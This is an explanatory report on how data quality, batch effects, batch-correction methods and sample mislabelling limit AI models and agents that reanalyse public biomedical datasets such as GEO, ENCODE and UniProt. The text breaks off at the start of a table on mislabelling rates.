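# Data quality as a limit on AI mining of public biomedical datasets

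## Public biomedical data and how AI learns from it

Public biomedical data are measurements of DNA, RNA, proteins and cells that researchers have shared for others to download and reuse. Over four decades the collections have grown to millions of samples, far more than any single laboratory could produce. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train models on these measurements and use software agents to reanalyse old studies for findings that the original researchers missed. A program can learn to play chess or Go well from the rules alone by playing against itself, but nobody has an equivalent set of rules for a cell. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) explains that biological AI therefore has to learn from large sets of measurements. Errors or omissions in those measurements directly affect what it can find.

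### What researchers measure

A human genome is a sequence of about three billion DNA letters, of four kinds. Sequencing machines read it in fragments, called reads, which software pieces together or matches to a reference genome. Biologists get most protein sequences by translating gene sequences on a computer, without handling the protein.

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genome. A liver cell differs from a neuron because different genes are active in it, and the cell copies its active genes into messenger RNA. Biologists call this activity gene expression and usually measure it by RNA sequencing (RNA-seq), in which a laboratory converts the RNA into DNA, sequences the fragments and counts how many came from each gene. The output is a table of counts, with a row for each gene and a column for each sample.

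In bulk RNA-seq, the sample is a piece of tissue with perhaps millions of cells, and each gene's count is a total over all of them. If the count for an immune gene doubles in a liver sample, the liver cells may have changed or more immune cells may have moved in, and the total looks the same either way. Single-cell RNA-seq avoids this ambiguity by attaching a different DNA barcode to the RNA of each cell before sequencing. However, it captures only a fraction of each cell's RNA, so many active genes show a count of zero.

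Before RNA-seq, most laboratories used microarrays, chips on which labelled RNA sticks to matching probes and glows. *Designing RNA sequencing experiments* reports that microarrays made up nearly 67 percent of expression data in 2013 and RNA-seq about 13 percent. By 2022, RNA-seq made up 70 percent of the data in the main public archive and microarrays less than 10 percent. Pooling two decades of liver studies therefore combines data from two quite different instruments.

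The remaining assays measure the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA and its packaging proteins that affect which genes are active. One of these marks is DNA methylation, a small chemical group attached to the DNA letter C. A common test treats the DNA so that unmethylated Cs appear as Ts in the sequence, and the share of reads that still show a C gives the level of methylation at that spot. Other marks are on histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. To map them with a method called ChIP-seq, a laboratory uses an antibody that binds one particular mark, pulls out the DNA attached to it and sequences that DNA. Places in the genome where many fragments pile up are called "peaks". With an antibody against a different protein, the same method shows where that protein binds to DNA. The results depend on the antibody, and one that also binds a similar mark will produce convincing peaks in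 the wrong places.

### Who holds the results

Public archives accept data from any researcher who meets their format rules. The largest for gene expression and epigenomic data is the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). It holds 8 million samples from more than 250,000 studies, according to *GEO uploader* (Domi, Noé and colleagues, 2026). GEO keeps the processed results, while the raw reads mostly go to NCBI's Sequence Read Archive (SRA).

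SRA exchanges its records with a European archive and a Japanese one, DDBJ, under an arrangement that dates to 1987, according to DDBJ's *INSDC minimal specifications for submitting nucleotide sequence data* (2026). The European archive holds over 37 million sets of raw reads, according to Yuan, Ahamed and colleagues (2025) in *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2025*. *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories* reports that the archive held 108 million billion DNA letters in January 2025, 67 million billion of them public, and estimates that the total doubles roughly every 45 months. China runs a separate archive, not yet a member of the exchange, which had reached 83 petabytes by August 2025, according to *Database resources of the National Genomics Data Center*.

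GenBank, also at NCBI, stores assembled sequences. The parts of its October 2026 release, which NCBI's *Introducing the dbGaP Study Registration System* (2026) lists among other news, add up to about 65.4 trillion letters in 7.0 billion records. (The headline of the same announcement gives 60.07 trillion, which does not match its own list.)

UniProt does the same job for proteins. Its January 2026 release had 203 million entries, of which curators had reviewed 574,627, under 0.3 percent, and software annotates the rest (UniProt, 2026). UniProt (2025) announced that, from that release on, it would keep unreviewed proteins only if they belong to a reference proteome, the protein set chosen to represent a species, or have important evidence such as an experimentally determined structure.

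A consortium works the other way round. Its member laboratories agree on samples, protocols and checks before anyone measures anything:

- ENCODE, a US-led project that began in 2003, maps the working parts of the human and mouse genomes, including protein binding and histone marks.
- Roadmap Epigenomics published 111 reference epigenomes of human tissues and cell types in 2015.
- The International Human Epigenome Consortium (IHEC) coordinates epigenome projects across countries.
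- The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) covers 33 cancers and over 11,000 tumour samples, as *Computational models for pan-cancer classification based on multi-omics data* reports, with gene expression, methylation and changes in gene copy number among its data types.
- GTEx measured gene expression in about 50 tissues from nearly 1,000 deceased donors.

Common rules make consortium data easier to combine than archive deposits, but the data are still not uniform because several centres produced them, often over many years.

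Depositors supply the metadata that describes each sample in an archive, such as its tissue, donor, disease and protocol. Domi and colleagues give the example of a study with 24 samples and over 15 fields for each, which comes to more than 360 entries, usually filled in by hand. Archives check these entries mainly for form. The European archive, for instance, compares each sample's metadata with a checklist of expected fields. This catches a missing field or a malformed date, but not a kidney sample whose tissue is entered as "liver".

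Archives also have loose rules for the results themselves. GEO requires processed data, but *A field-wide assessment of differential expression profiling by high-throughput sequencing* notes that GEO sets no standard format for the files, and the study's software failed to import 57,805 of the 647,092 files it tried. The archives have begun to tighten their rules. DDBJ and its two partners now share minimum specifications for deposits, and in June 2026 NCBI announced submission standards for SRA. These apply to new deposits, but most of the data AI systems can currently learn from was deposited under the older rules.

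### Training a model on the data

A foundation model is trained once on a large general dataset and then reused for many tasks. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) describe the usual training method in *AI for Biologists*. Software hides part of each training example, the model predicts the hidden part from the rest, and the software adjusts the model to reduce its error, across millions of examples. For a protein model such as ESM2, the hidden parts are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Single-cell models treat a cell as a list of genes, which for Geneformer is ranked by how active each gene is. Another single-cell model, scGPT, was trained on data from CZ CELLxGENE Discover, a database that now covers over 150 million cells.

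This kind of training needs no labels, which suits a field where raw measurements are plentiful and trustworthy labels are scarce. Users can then use the trained model with few labelled examples or none. They can feed its numerical summary of a sample (its "embedding") into a much simpler model, or continue the training on a small labelled dataset. A protein model can also score a mutation without labelled examples, based on how implausible the mutation makes the sequence.

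The model is trained to predict the values that laboratories recorded, including any errors the laboratories introduced. If samples from one sequencing centre share a quirk, learning the quirk improves the model's predictions, so training rewards it just as it rewards learning biology.

The collections are also smaller than they look. Cai and colleagues put the training set of ESM3, one of the largest protein models, at about 771 billion tokens (the units a model reads). That is about a twentieth of the 15 trillion used to train the language model Llama 3, though they caution that protein and text tokens do not carry the same amount of information. Many of the protein sequences are also near-copies of one another. UniProt's January 2026 release has 475 million distinct sequences, which form 189 million clusters when grouped at 90 percent identity or higher, and 60 million at 50 percent.

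### Sending an agent to reanalyse the data

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a multi-step task with software tools. For example, a researcher might ask an agent which genes change in fatty liver disease. The agent searches GEO's descriptions for suitable studies, downloads their count tables, sorts the samples into patients and healthy controls, runs a statistical test on each gene and writes up the result. Biomni, one such agent, draws on UniProt and other public resources. Agents have also started to call foundation models as tools.

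NCBI runs public human and mouse RNA-seq data through a single pipeline and publishes the resulting counts, which spares researchers the work of processing raw reads consistently. An AI agent that uses these counts avoids comparing numbers from dozens of custom pipelines.

AI still needs metadata to find relevant studies and sort their samples. A plain text search for "heart" will miss a relevant sample that its depositor described as "myocardial cell". *MetaHQ* (2026) addresses this problem by gathering high-quality annotations under a common vocabulary. It covers over 188,000 GEO samples, a little over 2 percent of what GEO holds. Older and less popular data are harder to reuse. *How far are we from the era of big data in transcriptomics?* examined some 45,000 bacterial microarray entries in GEO and found that only about 44 percent could be reliably reused, because standard formats were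 missing.

### What can be wrong with a dataset

Data quality means how well a dataset suits a particular question, so the same dataset can be reliable for one question and misleading for another. Four separate flaws can make it misleading.

Take a surgeon who removes a piece of liver, has it well mixed, and sends half to each of two laboratories. Each measures the same gene three times by bulk RNA-seq. The first gets 98, 103 and 99 reads per million; the second gets 131, 127 and 132. (The numbers are made up, but nothing about them would surprise anyone who works with such data.)

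The scatter within each laboratory is random noise. Sequencing reads a random sample of the RNA molecules, and handling and machines vary a little from run to run. Noise pushes a result up as often as down, so averaging reduces it. Four times as many independent repeats cut the typical error of the average in half.

The averages, 100 and 130, differ by 30, and since both laboratories had the same tissue, the difference must be a systematic error rather than biology. Perhaps the second laboratory used another extraction kit, or the tissue spent a night in the post. Repeating the measurements a thousand times in each laboratory would make both averages more exact but would not remove the difference. Biologists call a difference a batch effect when it comes from when, where or how someone made the measurements. Whether it matters depends on the question. The gene for albumin, the main protein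 of blood plasma, is extremely active in the liver and almost silent in blood cells, so a shift of 30 percent will never make a liver look like blood. The same shift would ruin a study of whether a drug raises the gene's activity by 20 percent, if one laboratory handled the treated patients and the other the untreated ones. NCBI's uniform counts remove the part of the shift that comes from software, but not the part that comes from laboratory work, which is already in the reads.

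If a technician at the second laboratory copies "healthy" from the row above into the record of a donor with cirrhosis, the record has a wrong label, or annotation error. The counts are as accurate as before, so checking for noise or batch effects won't reveal the mistake. It does harm when somebody sorts samples by that field, as an agent does. A foundation model trained on the counts alone would not be affected until someone fine-tuned it on the labels.

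The data also leave out whatever neither laboratory measured, such as DNA methylation. Both laboratories had tissue from one donor, who had fasted before the operation, so the data include nothing about a liver after a meal or a child's liver. More sequencing of the same piece, however careful, would not fill these gaps.

Public archives have large gaps that follow the interests of researchers. In *Targeted genome recovery of under-sequenced microbes from the Sequence Read Archive*, Hodgins, Lobb and colleagues (2026) found that ten species account for 55 percent of all genomes deposited in GenBank, while about 80 percent of bacterial species have only one genome. Some of these gaps can be filled without new sequencing. Hodgins and colleagues picked 804 of the species with a single genome and recovered new genomes for 472 of them by searching reads that other people had deposited for other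 purposes.

Gaps can also be hard to see, because a database may fill them by inference. In the reviewed part of UniProt, which is among the most carefully kept collections in biology, only 21.2 percent of the 576,073 entries in November 2026 had direct evidence that the protein exists (UniProt, 2026). For 66.9 percent, the evidence was the protein's resemblance to a relative in another species. This inference is usually sound, and UniProt marks it in each entry, but a model trained on the sequences alone does not receive that information.

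## Batch effects and what correction can recover

The two laboratories in the liver example had halves of the same tissue, so the cause of their 30 reads per million disagreement had to be technical. Studies in an archive rarely share tissue. They differ in donors and diseases as well as laboratories, and an analyst who pools them has to work out how much of a difference comes from each. Software for this has existed for nearly two decades. How well it works depends mostly on how the original researchers assigned samples to batches, usually before anyone thought of pooling the data.

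### A measurement as a sum

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, write the activity of one gene in one sample as a sum:

Y = α + β + γ + ε

Here α is the gene's average level, β is the effect of the sample's group (such as patients or healthy controls), γ is the effect of its batch, and ε is random error, which differs from sample to sample. Researchers want to know β but can observe only Y.

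Each gene has its own γ, so a batch may raise one gene, lower another and leave a third unchanged. Rescaling a whole sample therefore does not remove the effect. Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, compare the batch effect to a watermark on a run of printed posters that adjusting the overall colours will not remove.

A batch can be as small as one day's work. Oytam and colleagues kept the laboratory, temperature, humidity, operator and reagents the same in two of their own studies, but batch effects still accounted for as much as 40 percent of the variance in the data.

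### Three layouts of one experiment

Suppose a laboratory measures a gene in six samples from group A and six from group B, and needs two batches to do it. The gene's true level is 100 in A and 106 in B, a difference of 6, but every measurement in the second batch is 10 too high. The table shows the difference an analyst would find under three ways of dividing the samples between the batches, ignoring random error.

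| Layout | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | No correction | Mean-centring | Two-way model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 A, 3 B | 3 A, 3 B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 5 A, 1 B | 1 A, 5 B | 12.7 | 3.3 | 6 |
| Fully confounded | 6 A | 6 B | 16 | 0 | no unique answer |

In the balanced layout, the extra 10 raises both group averages equally, so their difference is still 6. But if an analyst ignores the batches, the samples within each group look more variable than they are, which can hide a real difference. In the unbalanced layout, the second batch raises five of the six B samples but only one of the A samples, which adds 6.7 to the difference.

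In the fully confounded layout, the difference is 16, and the data cannot show that 6 of it comes from the groups and 10 from the batches. *Is it species or is it batch?* (Irizarry, 2015) explains why using a total of 10. A group effect of 7 and a batch effect of 3 fit the data exactly as well as 3 and 7, or any other pair that adds up to 10.

When all the cases are in one batch and all the controls are in another, no software can separate the biological difference from the batch effect using the data alone. A true difference of 6 with a batch shift of 10 produces the same data as no true difference with a shift of 16, so a program must give the same output for both and be wrong about at least one. More samples with the same layout would only make the estimate of the combined difference, 16, more precise. Separating the two effects takes outside information, such as a new experiment or an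 assumption about how large the batch effect can be.

Such layouts occur in practice. A lecture on experimental design from Bioconductor, an open collection of genomics software, describes a 2007 comparison of gene expression in people of European and Asian ancestry. In that study, 78 percent of genes appeared to differ, but the laboratory had processed all the European samples before the Asian ones, sometimes by years. Comparing the samples by processing time instead found differences in 96 percent of genes.

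Pooling studies that were each well designed can also produce a confounded layout. If an analyst combines patients from a hospital study that has no healthy controls with controls from GTEx, every patient comes from one source and every control from another.

### How correction works

Mean-centring, the simplest method, subtracts each batch's average from the measurements in that batch. It assumes that the batches would have the same average without technical effects. This assumption fails in the unbalanced layout. The batch averages are 101 and 115, a gap of 14 rather than 10, because the second batch contains more of the group with the higher level. Subtracting them removes part of the real difference and leaves 3.3. Nygaard and colleagues show that with three or more groups, mean-centring can even create a difference between two groups that are the same.

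A two-way model estimates the group effect and the batch effect together by comparing groups only within a batch, where the batch effect is the same for every sample. Group B exceeds group A by 6 in both batches, so the group effect is 6 and the remaining gap between the batches, 10, is the batch effect. The analyst can then subtract 10 from every value in the second batch. In the fully confounded layout, no batch contains both groups, so the model cannot make this comparison.

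ComBat, which dates from 2007, adds two refinements. It allows batches to differ in spread as well as in average, and it borrows information across genes, which matters when a batch has only a handful of samples. It works in three steps:

1. For each gene, ComBat fits a model with a group effect, a batch shift (γ) and a batch spread factor (δ).
2. It compares the shifts and spread factors of all genes in a batch and pulls each gene's estimates towards the typical values for that batch. A gene with a wild estimate based on four samples gets a more moderate one.
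3. It subtracts the shift from each measurement, divides what is left of the random error by the spread factor, and adds the gene's group level back.

For example, a sample might read 119 in a group whose level is 106 and a batch with a shift of 10 and a spread factor of 1.5. Its leftover error is 119 − 106 − 10 = 3. Dividing by the spread factor gives 2, and adding back the group level gives a corrected value of 108.

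ComBat behaves much like a two-way model if the user supplies the group labels. Otherwise, it behaves much like mean-centring and shrinks real differences between groups in unbalanced designs.

ComBat can also remove a lot of variance when batch effects are weak. Oytam and colleagues ran it on three datasets and found that it removed 48 percent of the variance from the one with the strongest batch effects and 49 percent from the one with the weakest. Much of what it removed from the latter may have been biological variation. Their own method, which stops when the risk of removing biological variation passes a limit set by the user, removed 37 and 17 percent, respectively. They were promoting a rival to ComBat, but that does not easily explain why ComBat removed nearly the same share of variance from such different datasets.

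### The mouse ENCODE dispute

A disagreement over data from the mouse branch of ENCODE shows what these methods can do with a real, badly confounded dataset. In 2014 the consortium reported that gene expression in human and mouse tissues grouped more by species than by tissue. A companion paper by Lin, Lin and colleagues, *Comparison of the transcriptional landscapes between human and mouse tissues*, presented the detailed evidence. By this account, gene expression in a mouse heart resembles that in a mouse liver or brain more than that in a human heart, as Madhusoodanan explains in *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?*. Most earlier work had found the opposite, and the result cast doubt on the mouse as a model for human biology.

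Lin and colleagues knew that the older public data were confounded because different laboratories had sequenced the two species at different times, so they relied on new RNA-seq data from 13 tissues in each species. One laboratory had processed all the new data with one protocol.

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, obtained the raw files and used the identifier that the sequencing machine attaches to each read. It records the machine, run and lane, so they could reconstruct which samples had shared a lane. They could not have done this from the table of counts alone. The laboratory had sequenced the 26 samples in five batches, only one of which contained both species. The other four formed two pairs, each with a human batch and a mouse batch of nearly the same tissues.

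They first reproduced the original result, in which samples grouped by species. After they applied ComBat with batch, species and tissue in the model, the samples grouped by tissue. To see what remained of the species difference, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which samples vary most. The first direction to separate the species was the sixth, which held 6 percent of the variation, while the first five together held 56 percent. They also changed many other steps, but only the batch correction made a large difference.

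The corrected result does not prove that tissues matter more than species. Four of the five batches contained only one species, so only the few samples in the mixed batch can separate the effect of species from that of batch. If human and mouse tissues do differ a great deal, the correction will have removed most of that difference along with the batch effect. Irizarry made this point, as did Gilad and Mizrahi-Man, who called the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong". They also admitted that they found grouping by tissue more intuitive and would have been readier to accept an analysis that produced it.

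Irizarry had seen this problem before in a 2005 microarray study, which also concluded that tissues group by species. Follow-up work traced that result to the use of different chips for human and mouse. He notes that RNA-seq does not fully avoid the problem, because the two genomes have different sequences and the protocol may treat them differently.

Shin Lin, the first author, responded by repeating a small version of the experiment with his team, this time without confounding species with lane or machine. The samples still grouped by species, so the sequencing run could not be the whole explanation. Differences that arose earlier, such as in the delay between death and tissue collection or in the preservation method, could still have contributed.

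Sudmant, Alexis and Burge (2015), in *Meta-analysis of RNA-seq expression data across species, tissues and studies*, then compared both rounds of sequencing with two other multi-species studies. Within each dataset, they counted how often a sample's closest match was the same tissue in another species rather than another tissue in the same species. In the two other studies the figure was 79 to 98 percent, depending on the method of comparison. It was 26 to 50 percent in the original ENCODE data and 41 to 67 percent after resequencing. The original data also stood out because its mouse tissues were almost three times as far from the same tissues in other studies as those studies were from one another. The original data therefore had a real batch effect, and removing it by resequencing moved the result partway towards grouping by tissue.

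Much of the remaining gap came from the choice of tissues. Lin's list included several similar ones, such as the colon and the small bowel. These were also close together in GTEx, which suggests that their similarity is biological. When Sudmant and colleagues restricted every dataset to the five tissues they all shared (brain, heart, kidney, liver and testis), the samples grouped by tissue. Human and mouse samples apparently group by tissue when the tissues are very different from one another and by species when the tissues are similar.

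This explanation came from resequencing and independent datasets. The ComBat result was a valuable warning that the original claim depended on the layout, but ComBat could not have supplied the explanation.

Sudmant and colleagues' comparison also supports pooling data from different studies. With the first ENCODE run excluded, the same mouse tissue in two studies was typically 0.11 to 0.18 apart on their scale, while the same tissue in two species was 0.33 to 0.37 apart. The differences between laboratories were thus smaller than the differences between species. A subtle disease effect would not exceed the laboratory differences by such a margin.

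### Why corrected data look too certain

Analysts often remove batch effects from a table, then run an ordinary statistical test on the corrected data as if the batches had never existed. Nygaard and colleagues showed that this makes the results look more certain than they are, even when the design is only unbalanced and a two-way model gives the right answer on average.

The estimate of a batch effect contains some error, so subtracting it leaves every sample in the batch off by the same amount. The samples in a batch are therefore not independent, although the test that follows assumes they are. The error cancels if the groups are evenly spread over the batches, but otherwise it creates an apparent difference between the groups.

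The 12-sample unbalanced layout shows the size of the problem. Nygaard and colleagues measure the information in a comparison of nA samples with nB samples by

ν = 1 / (1/nA + 1/nB)

The variance of the estimated difference is the variance of a single measurement divided by ν, so a larger ν means a more precise estimate. Since the two-way model compares groups only within batches, each batch contributes its own ν. For five samples against one, that is 1 / (1/5 + 1/1) = 0.83, and the two batches together give an effective experiment size of 1.67. The test in the second step does not account for batches and treats the data as six samples against six, for which ν is 1 / (1/6 + 1/6) = 3.

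The test therefore assumes a variance that is too small by a factor of 3/1.67 = 1.8, and the squared test statistic is 1.8 times too large. In a large study, a threshold meant to let through 5 percent of the genes that do not differ would let through about 14 percent. The distortion is worse at the strict thresholds that genomics uses. A threshold of 0.1 percent would let through about 1.4 percent, so among 20,000 genes with no difference, an analyst expecting 20 false positives would get around 280.

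Adding samples in the same layout does not make the test less overconfident. With 120 samples split 50 to 10 in one batch and 10 to 50 in the other, the effective size is 16.7 and the nominal size is 30, so the ratio is still 1.8. The estimates improve, but the test overstates their certainty by the same factor. Nygaard and colleagues simulated 12, 120 and 1,200 samples of random numbers, added batch effects to a tenth of the genes, ran the two-step procedure, and found excess false positives at every size.

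A batch that contains only one of the groups adds to the nominal sample size but has an effective size of zero. A pooled dataset with many such batches can be very large and still contain very little information about the comparison between the groups.

For their real example, Nygaard and colleagues used a study comparing Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug, with a generic version. The study measured cells treated with Copaxone (34 samples), the generic (11) or other treatments (60) on 17 microarray chips, several of which held only one of the two drugs. Nygaard and colleagues found 2,011 genes that differed between the drugs when they followed the published two-step method, but only 11 when they left the data uncorrected and included the batch in the final test.

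The figure of 11 is disputed. Scientists at Immuneering, the company behind the original study, replied that other methods suited to unbalanced designs found far more genes. Immuneering's *Letter to the Editor response* (2016) points out that the analysis with 11 results also averaged technical replicates (repeated measurements of the same sample), which the original study had counted as separate observations. Nygaard and colleagues say that counting them separately strongly influences the results whatever the batch correction.

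Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who include one of ComBat's creators, later reanalysed the same data in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction*. They found 1,928 differing genes with ordinary ComBat and none with a version that accounts for the dependence between corrected samples. They acknowledge that other models have found differences. There is good evidence that the list of some 2,000 genes was mostly an artefact, but it does not show how many genes really differ.

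Milder imbalance does less harm. Nygaard and colleagues found 1,003 results in an experiment that the creators of ComBat had used to demonstrate it, but only 377 when they included batch in the final test. The three batches held 6 and 2, 3 and 4, and 9 and 6 samples of the two groups, for which the formula gives only about 6 percent inflation. Most of the drop must therefore have another cause, perhaps a difference in how the two methods estimate each gene's variance.

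Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the alternatives in a simulation based on a bladder cancer study with five batches, which held the following numbers of cancer samples and controls: 11 and 0, 14 and 4, 0 and 4, 0 and 5, and 15 and 4. They simulated 20,000 genes, of which 2,000 truly differed. For each method, the table gives the share of unchanged genes it wrongly flagged at a 5 percent threshold and, in brackets, the share of truly different genes it found.

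| Method | Small batch effects | Large batch effects |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.3% (97.3%) | 31.2% (76.8%) |
| ComBat, then an ordinary test | 18.3% (99.6%) | 3.5% (98.2%) |
| Batch included in the test | 5.1% (98.5%) | 8.3% (89.7%) |
| ComBat with adjustment for dependence | 4.8% (98.6%) | 0.6% (93.4%) |

For this layout, Nygaard and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of 1.9, which should produce a false-positive rate of about 15 percent. When the simulated batches differed in average but not in spread, ComBat's rate was 14.6 percent for small shifts and 15.5 percent for large ones. After the usual adjustment for testing many genes at once, ComBat's list with small batch effects had 3,264 genes, of which 1,286 (39.4 percent) were false positives. The adjustment was supposed to keep that share at 5 percent.

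No method is best in every column. ComBat performed well when the batches differed greatly in spread, which a simple test cannot handle. It also performed better than no correction in every unbalanced case where the batches differed in average. When the batches differed slightly in spread and not in average, ComBat did worse, wrongly flagging 10.9 percent of the unchanged genes, compared with 4.8 percent without correction. For balanced designs, Li, Zhang and colleagues still recommend plain ComBat.

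An analyst with an unbalanced dataset is usually safest keeping the original values and including batch as a variable in the final test. This isn't possible with a downloaded table that has already been corrected. Nygaard and colleagues examined some of the papers that cite ComBat and found that most described its use in a sentence or two, often without stating whether the group labels had been supplied. If they had, the correction used those labels to adjust the data, and a classifier trained on the result can score well by detecting differences that the correction created. Something similar happened in a since-retracted study of microbes in TCGA tumours, where a normalisation step gave each cancer type an artificial signature.

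### Matching cells across batches

Single-cell data need a different approach, because a batch may shift measurements from neurons and immune cells differently. The software has to match corresponding cells across batches before it can estimate the shift. Biologists call this step integration.

A widely copied method from 2018 uses mutual nearest neighbours. For each cell in either of two batches, the software finds the most similar cells in the other batch. If two cells are each among the other's most similar, it treats them as the same type and takes the difference between them as the batch effect. Harmony groups similar cells into clusters that mix the batches and adjusts each cluster separately. scVI trains a neural network to compress each cell into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the cell's counts from that list and the batch label. Since the network receives the label separately,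 the list does not need to contain information about the batch.

These correction methods all assume that the batches largely contain the same kinds of cell. A cell type that appears in only one batch is confounded with that batch, and the software may merge it with similar cell types from other batches. *Toward informed batch correction for single-cell transcriptome integration* (Li, Lücken and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the Human Lung Cell Atlas, which combined 14 datasets with leading methods. One of the original studies had identified megakaryocytes, which produce platelets, and another had identified regulatory T cells, which restrain immune responses. After integration, neither could be told apart from other cells, so a search of the integrated atlas alone would miss them.

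Pushing harder for agreement between batches can remove more of the biological signal. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the batch from the compressed list of numbers representing each cell, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. If one batch has more of some cell type, the first network can remove information about the batch only by also removing information about the cell type. Hrovatin, Moinfar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects*, found that adversarial training does remove biological signal. Compressing the list more strongly, another common way to strengthen the correction, did not improve integration. They propose a different method for difficult cases such as combining species or combining whole cells with isolated nuclei.

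Benchmarks disagree about which correction method is best, partly because they measure different things. Most score how well a method mixes batches and keeps known cell types apart, and earlier comparisons using these scores recommended both LIGER and Harmony. Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses are often poorly calibrated*, added a test of whether a method alters data that need no correction. They split a single dataset at random into two artificial batches with no batch effect between them, so a sound method should change almost nothing. Many of the eight widely used methods they tested altered the data measurably, and mutual nearest neighbours, scVI and LIGER were among the worst. Only Harmony did well on all their tests.

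Foundation models have not changed the ranking of batch-correction methods much so far. Li, Lücken and colleagues cite a comparison on 11 datasets in which Harmony often corrected batch effects better than seven foundation models. Models trained on pooled data can also learn to identify which laboratory produced the data.

Users of these methods also have to decide what counts as a batch, with little guidance, and they usually treat each sample as its own batch. In a study of a disease, each sample comes from a person who either has the disease or does not, so disease is fully confounded with batch, and a method that makes all samples look alike tends to remove the effect of the disease. Differences between donors may be unwanted in a catalogue of cell types but are what a study of patients is meant to measure. The lung atlas team chose its batch variable by testing how much variation each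 candidate variable explained, but Li, Lücken and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown that this works across other datasets.

Some methods avoid the matching problem by using other information. Droplets that capture single cells also capture loose RNA from burst cells, in amounts that vary between batches. Tools such as SoupX estimate this contamination from droplets that contain no cell and subtract it, without comparing batches. Other methods, such as scANVI, use existing cell-type labels to preserve the differences between types during correction. They can protect only labelled types, and any mistakes in the labels carry over into the correction.

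### Declining to answer

Every method described so far will return numbers for a badly confounded dataset, with at most a warning. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, argue that software should sometimes return no result. They treat the batch effect as a causal question about how a person's measurement would have changed if another site had made it. Researchers can estimate this from the data only if the sites measured comparable people.

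Suppose one clinic scans mostly young people and another mostly old people. A standard correction fits the effect of age across both clinics, usually as a straight line, and relies on that line at ages where only one clinic has data. In simulations, this worked when the true effect of age was a straight line. When the effect was curved and the age ranges overlapped little, the correction could leave the clinics' data as different as before, or more so.

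Bridgeford and colleagues propose an alternative that first matches people across sites by recorded traits such as age and sex, and discards anyone without a counterpart. It then uses ComBat to estimate the batch effect from the matched people only. The user can apply this estimate to other people with similar traits. If too few matches remain, the method returns no estimate.

Researchers tried a matching method for detecting batch effects on 27 brain-imaging datasets with more than 1,700 people. For 242 of the 351 possible pairs of datasets, fewer than 30 scans remained after matching, so the method produced no result. It detected a batch effect in 66.1 percent of the remaining pairs. A conventional test, which adjusts for age, sex and continent without matching, found a difference in only 26.9 percent of its comparisons. When the populations barely overlapped, the conventional test almost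 never found a difference, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign that the datasets were safe to combine.

Matching discards data and accounts only for recorded traits. The imaging datasets shared only three (age, sex and continent), and matching on more would have reduced the overlap further. Measuring the same people at every site avoids most of these problems, as does including a shared reference material in every batch.

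Bridgeford and colleagues tested their method on brain scans, and gene expression data may behave differently. But groups must be comparable whatever is being measured, and this is hard to ensure with public archives. Li, Lücken and colleagues describe the technical metadata of public single-cell datasets as often wrong, incomplete or missing, and biological details such as age and disease state as even scarcer. For many pairs of studies, an analyst could not check whether the donors were comparable.

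## Annotation errors and how they spread

Batch correction relies on labels that depositors entered, such as which samples came from patients, and a wrong label leaves no obvious trace in the output. Sequence labels, such as a protein's function or the species a stretch of DNA came from, can also be wrong. These errors can spread because databases copy labels from one sequence to similar ones, whereas a mislabelled sample usually harms only the studies that use it.

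### Checking a sample against its own data

The simplest way to check a sample against its donor's record is by sex. The gene XIST is normally active only in cells with two X chromosomes, while KDM5D and RPS4Y1 lie on the Y chromosome. Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, compared the activity of these three genes with the recorded sex of the donors in 70 human datasets. If a sample recorded as male has high XIST and no activity from the Y chromosome, either it came from someone else or the donor's sex was recorded wrongly, unless the donor has one of the rare genetic conditions that produce such a mismatch. Flynn, Chang and Altman (2021), in *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data*, trained a model on genes from both chromosomes to check hundreds of thousands of samples.

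A similar check works for the chips that measure DNA methylation. Men have one X chromosome and women have two, so in samples from men, probes for the X chromosome glow less brightly and probes for the Y chromosome glow more brightly. Heiss and Just (2018), in *Identifying mislabeled and contaminated DNA methylation microarray data*, applied this test to 80 datasets in GEO. The chip they studied also has 65 probes that read common genetic variants, which together act as a fingerprint of the donor. In a dataset of identical twins, twins matched on at least 96 percent of these variants, while people from different pairs matched on at most 66 percent. Comparing fingerprints can therefore show that two samples labeled with the same donor came from different people, or that samples labeled with different donors came from the same person.

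Sequencing data are harder to compare because two experiments on the same cells may read different parts of the genome. Javed, Farjoun and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting sample swaps in diverse NGS data types using linkage disequilibrium*, give an example in which two ChIP-seq datasets, reduced to a twentieth of their reads, covered 8 percent and 2 percent of the genome but overlapped on only 0.02 percent. Their software can compare datasets even if none of their reads overlap, because people inherit neighbouring variants together in blocks, and a read over one variant gives information about the others in its block.

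For each block, the software calculates how likely the reads would be if both datasets came from one person, and divides that by how likely they would be if the datasets came from two people. For a variant whose rarer letter makes up 10 percent of the copies in the population, about 81 percent of people have two copies of the common letter and 1 percent have two copies of the rare one. If both datasets clearly show two rare copies, the ratio is 1/0.01, or 100 to 1 in favour of a single donor. If both show two common copies, the ratio is only 1/0.81, or about 1.2 to 1, because most pairs of strangers would match as well. A clear mismatch is strong evidence against a single donor. The software adds the logarithms of the ratios over all the blocks, and a strongly negative total means that the datasets came from different people.

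Javed and colleagues tested the software on ENCODE data with verified donors. It never mistook different donors for the same one in 34,336 pairs, and it wrongly separated about 0.01 percent of the 9,767 pairs that shared a donor.

### How often sample labels are wrong

The table compares the results of these checks. ENCODE counts each experiment as a dataset, so the last column does not apply to it.

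| Collection | Check | Wrong labels | Datasets or studies with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
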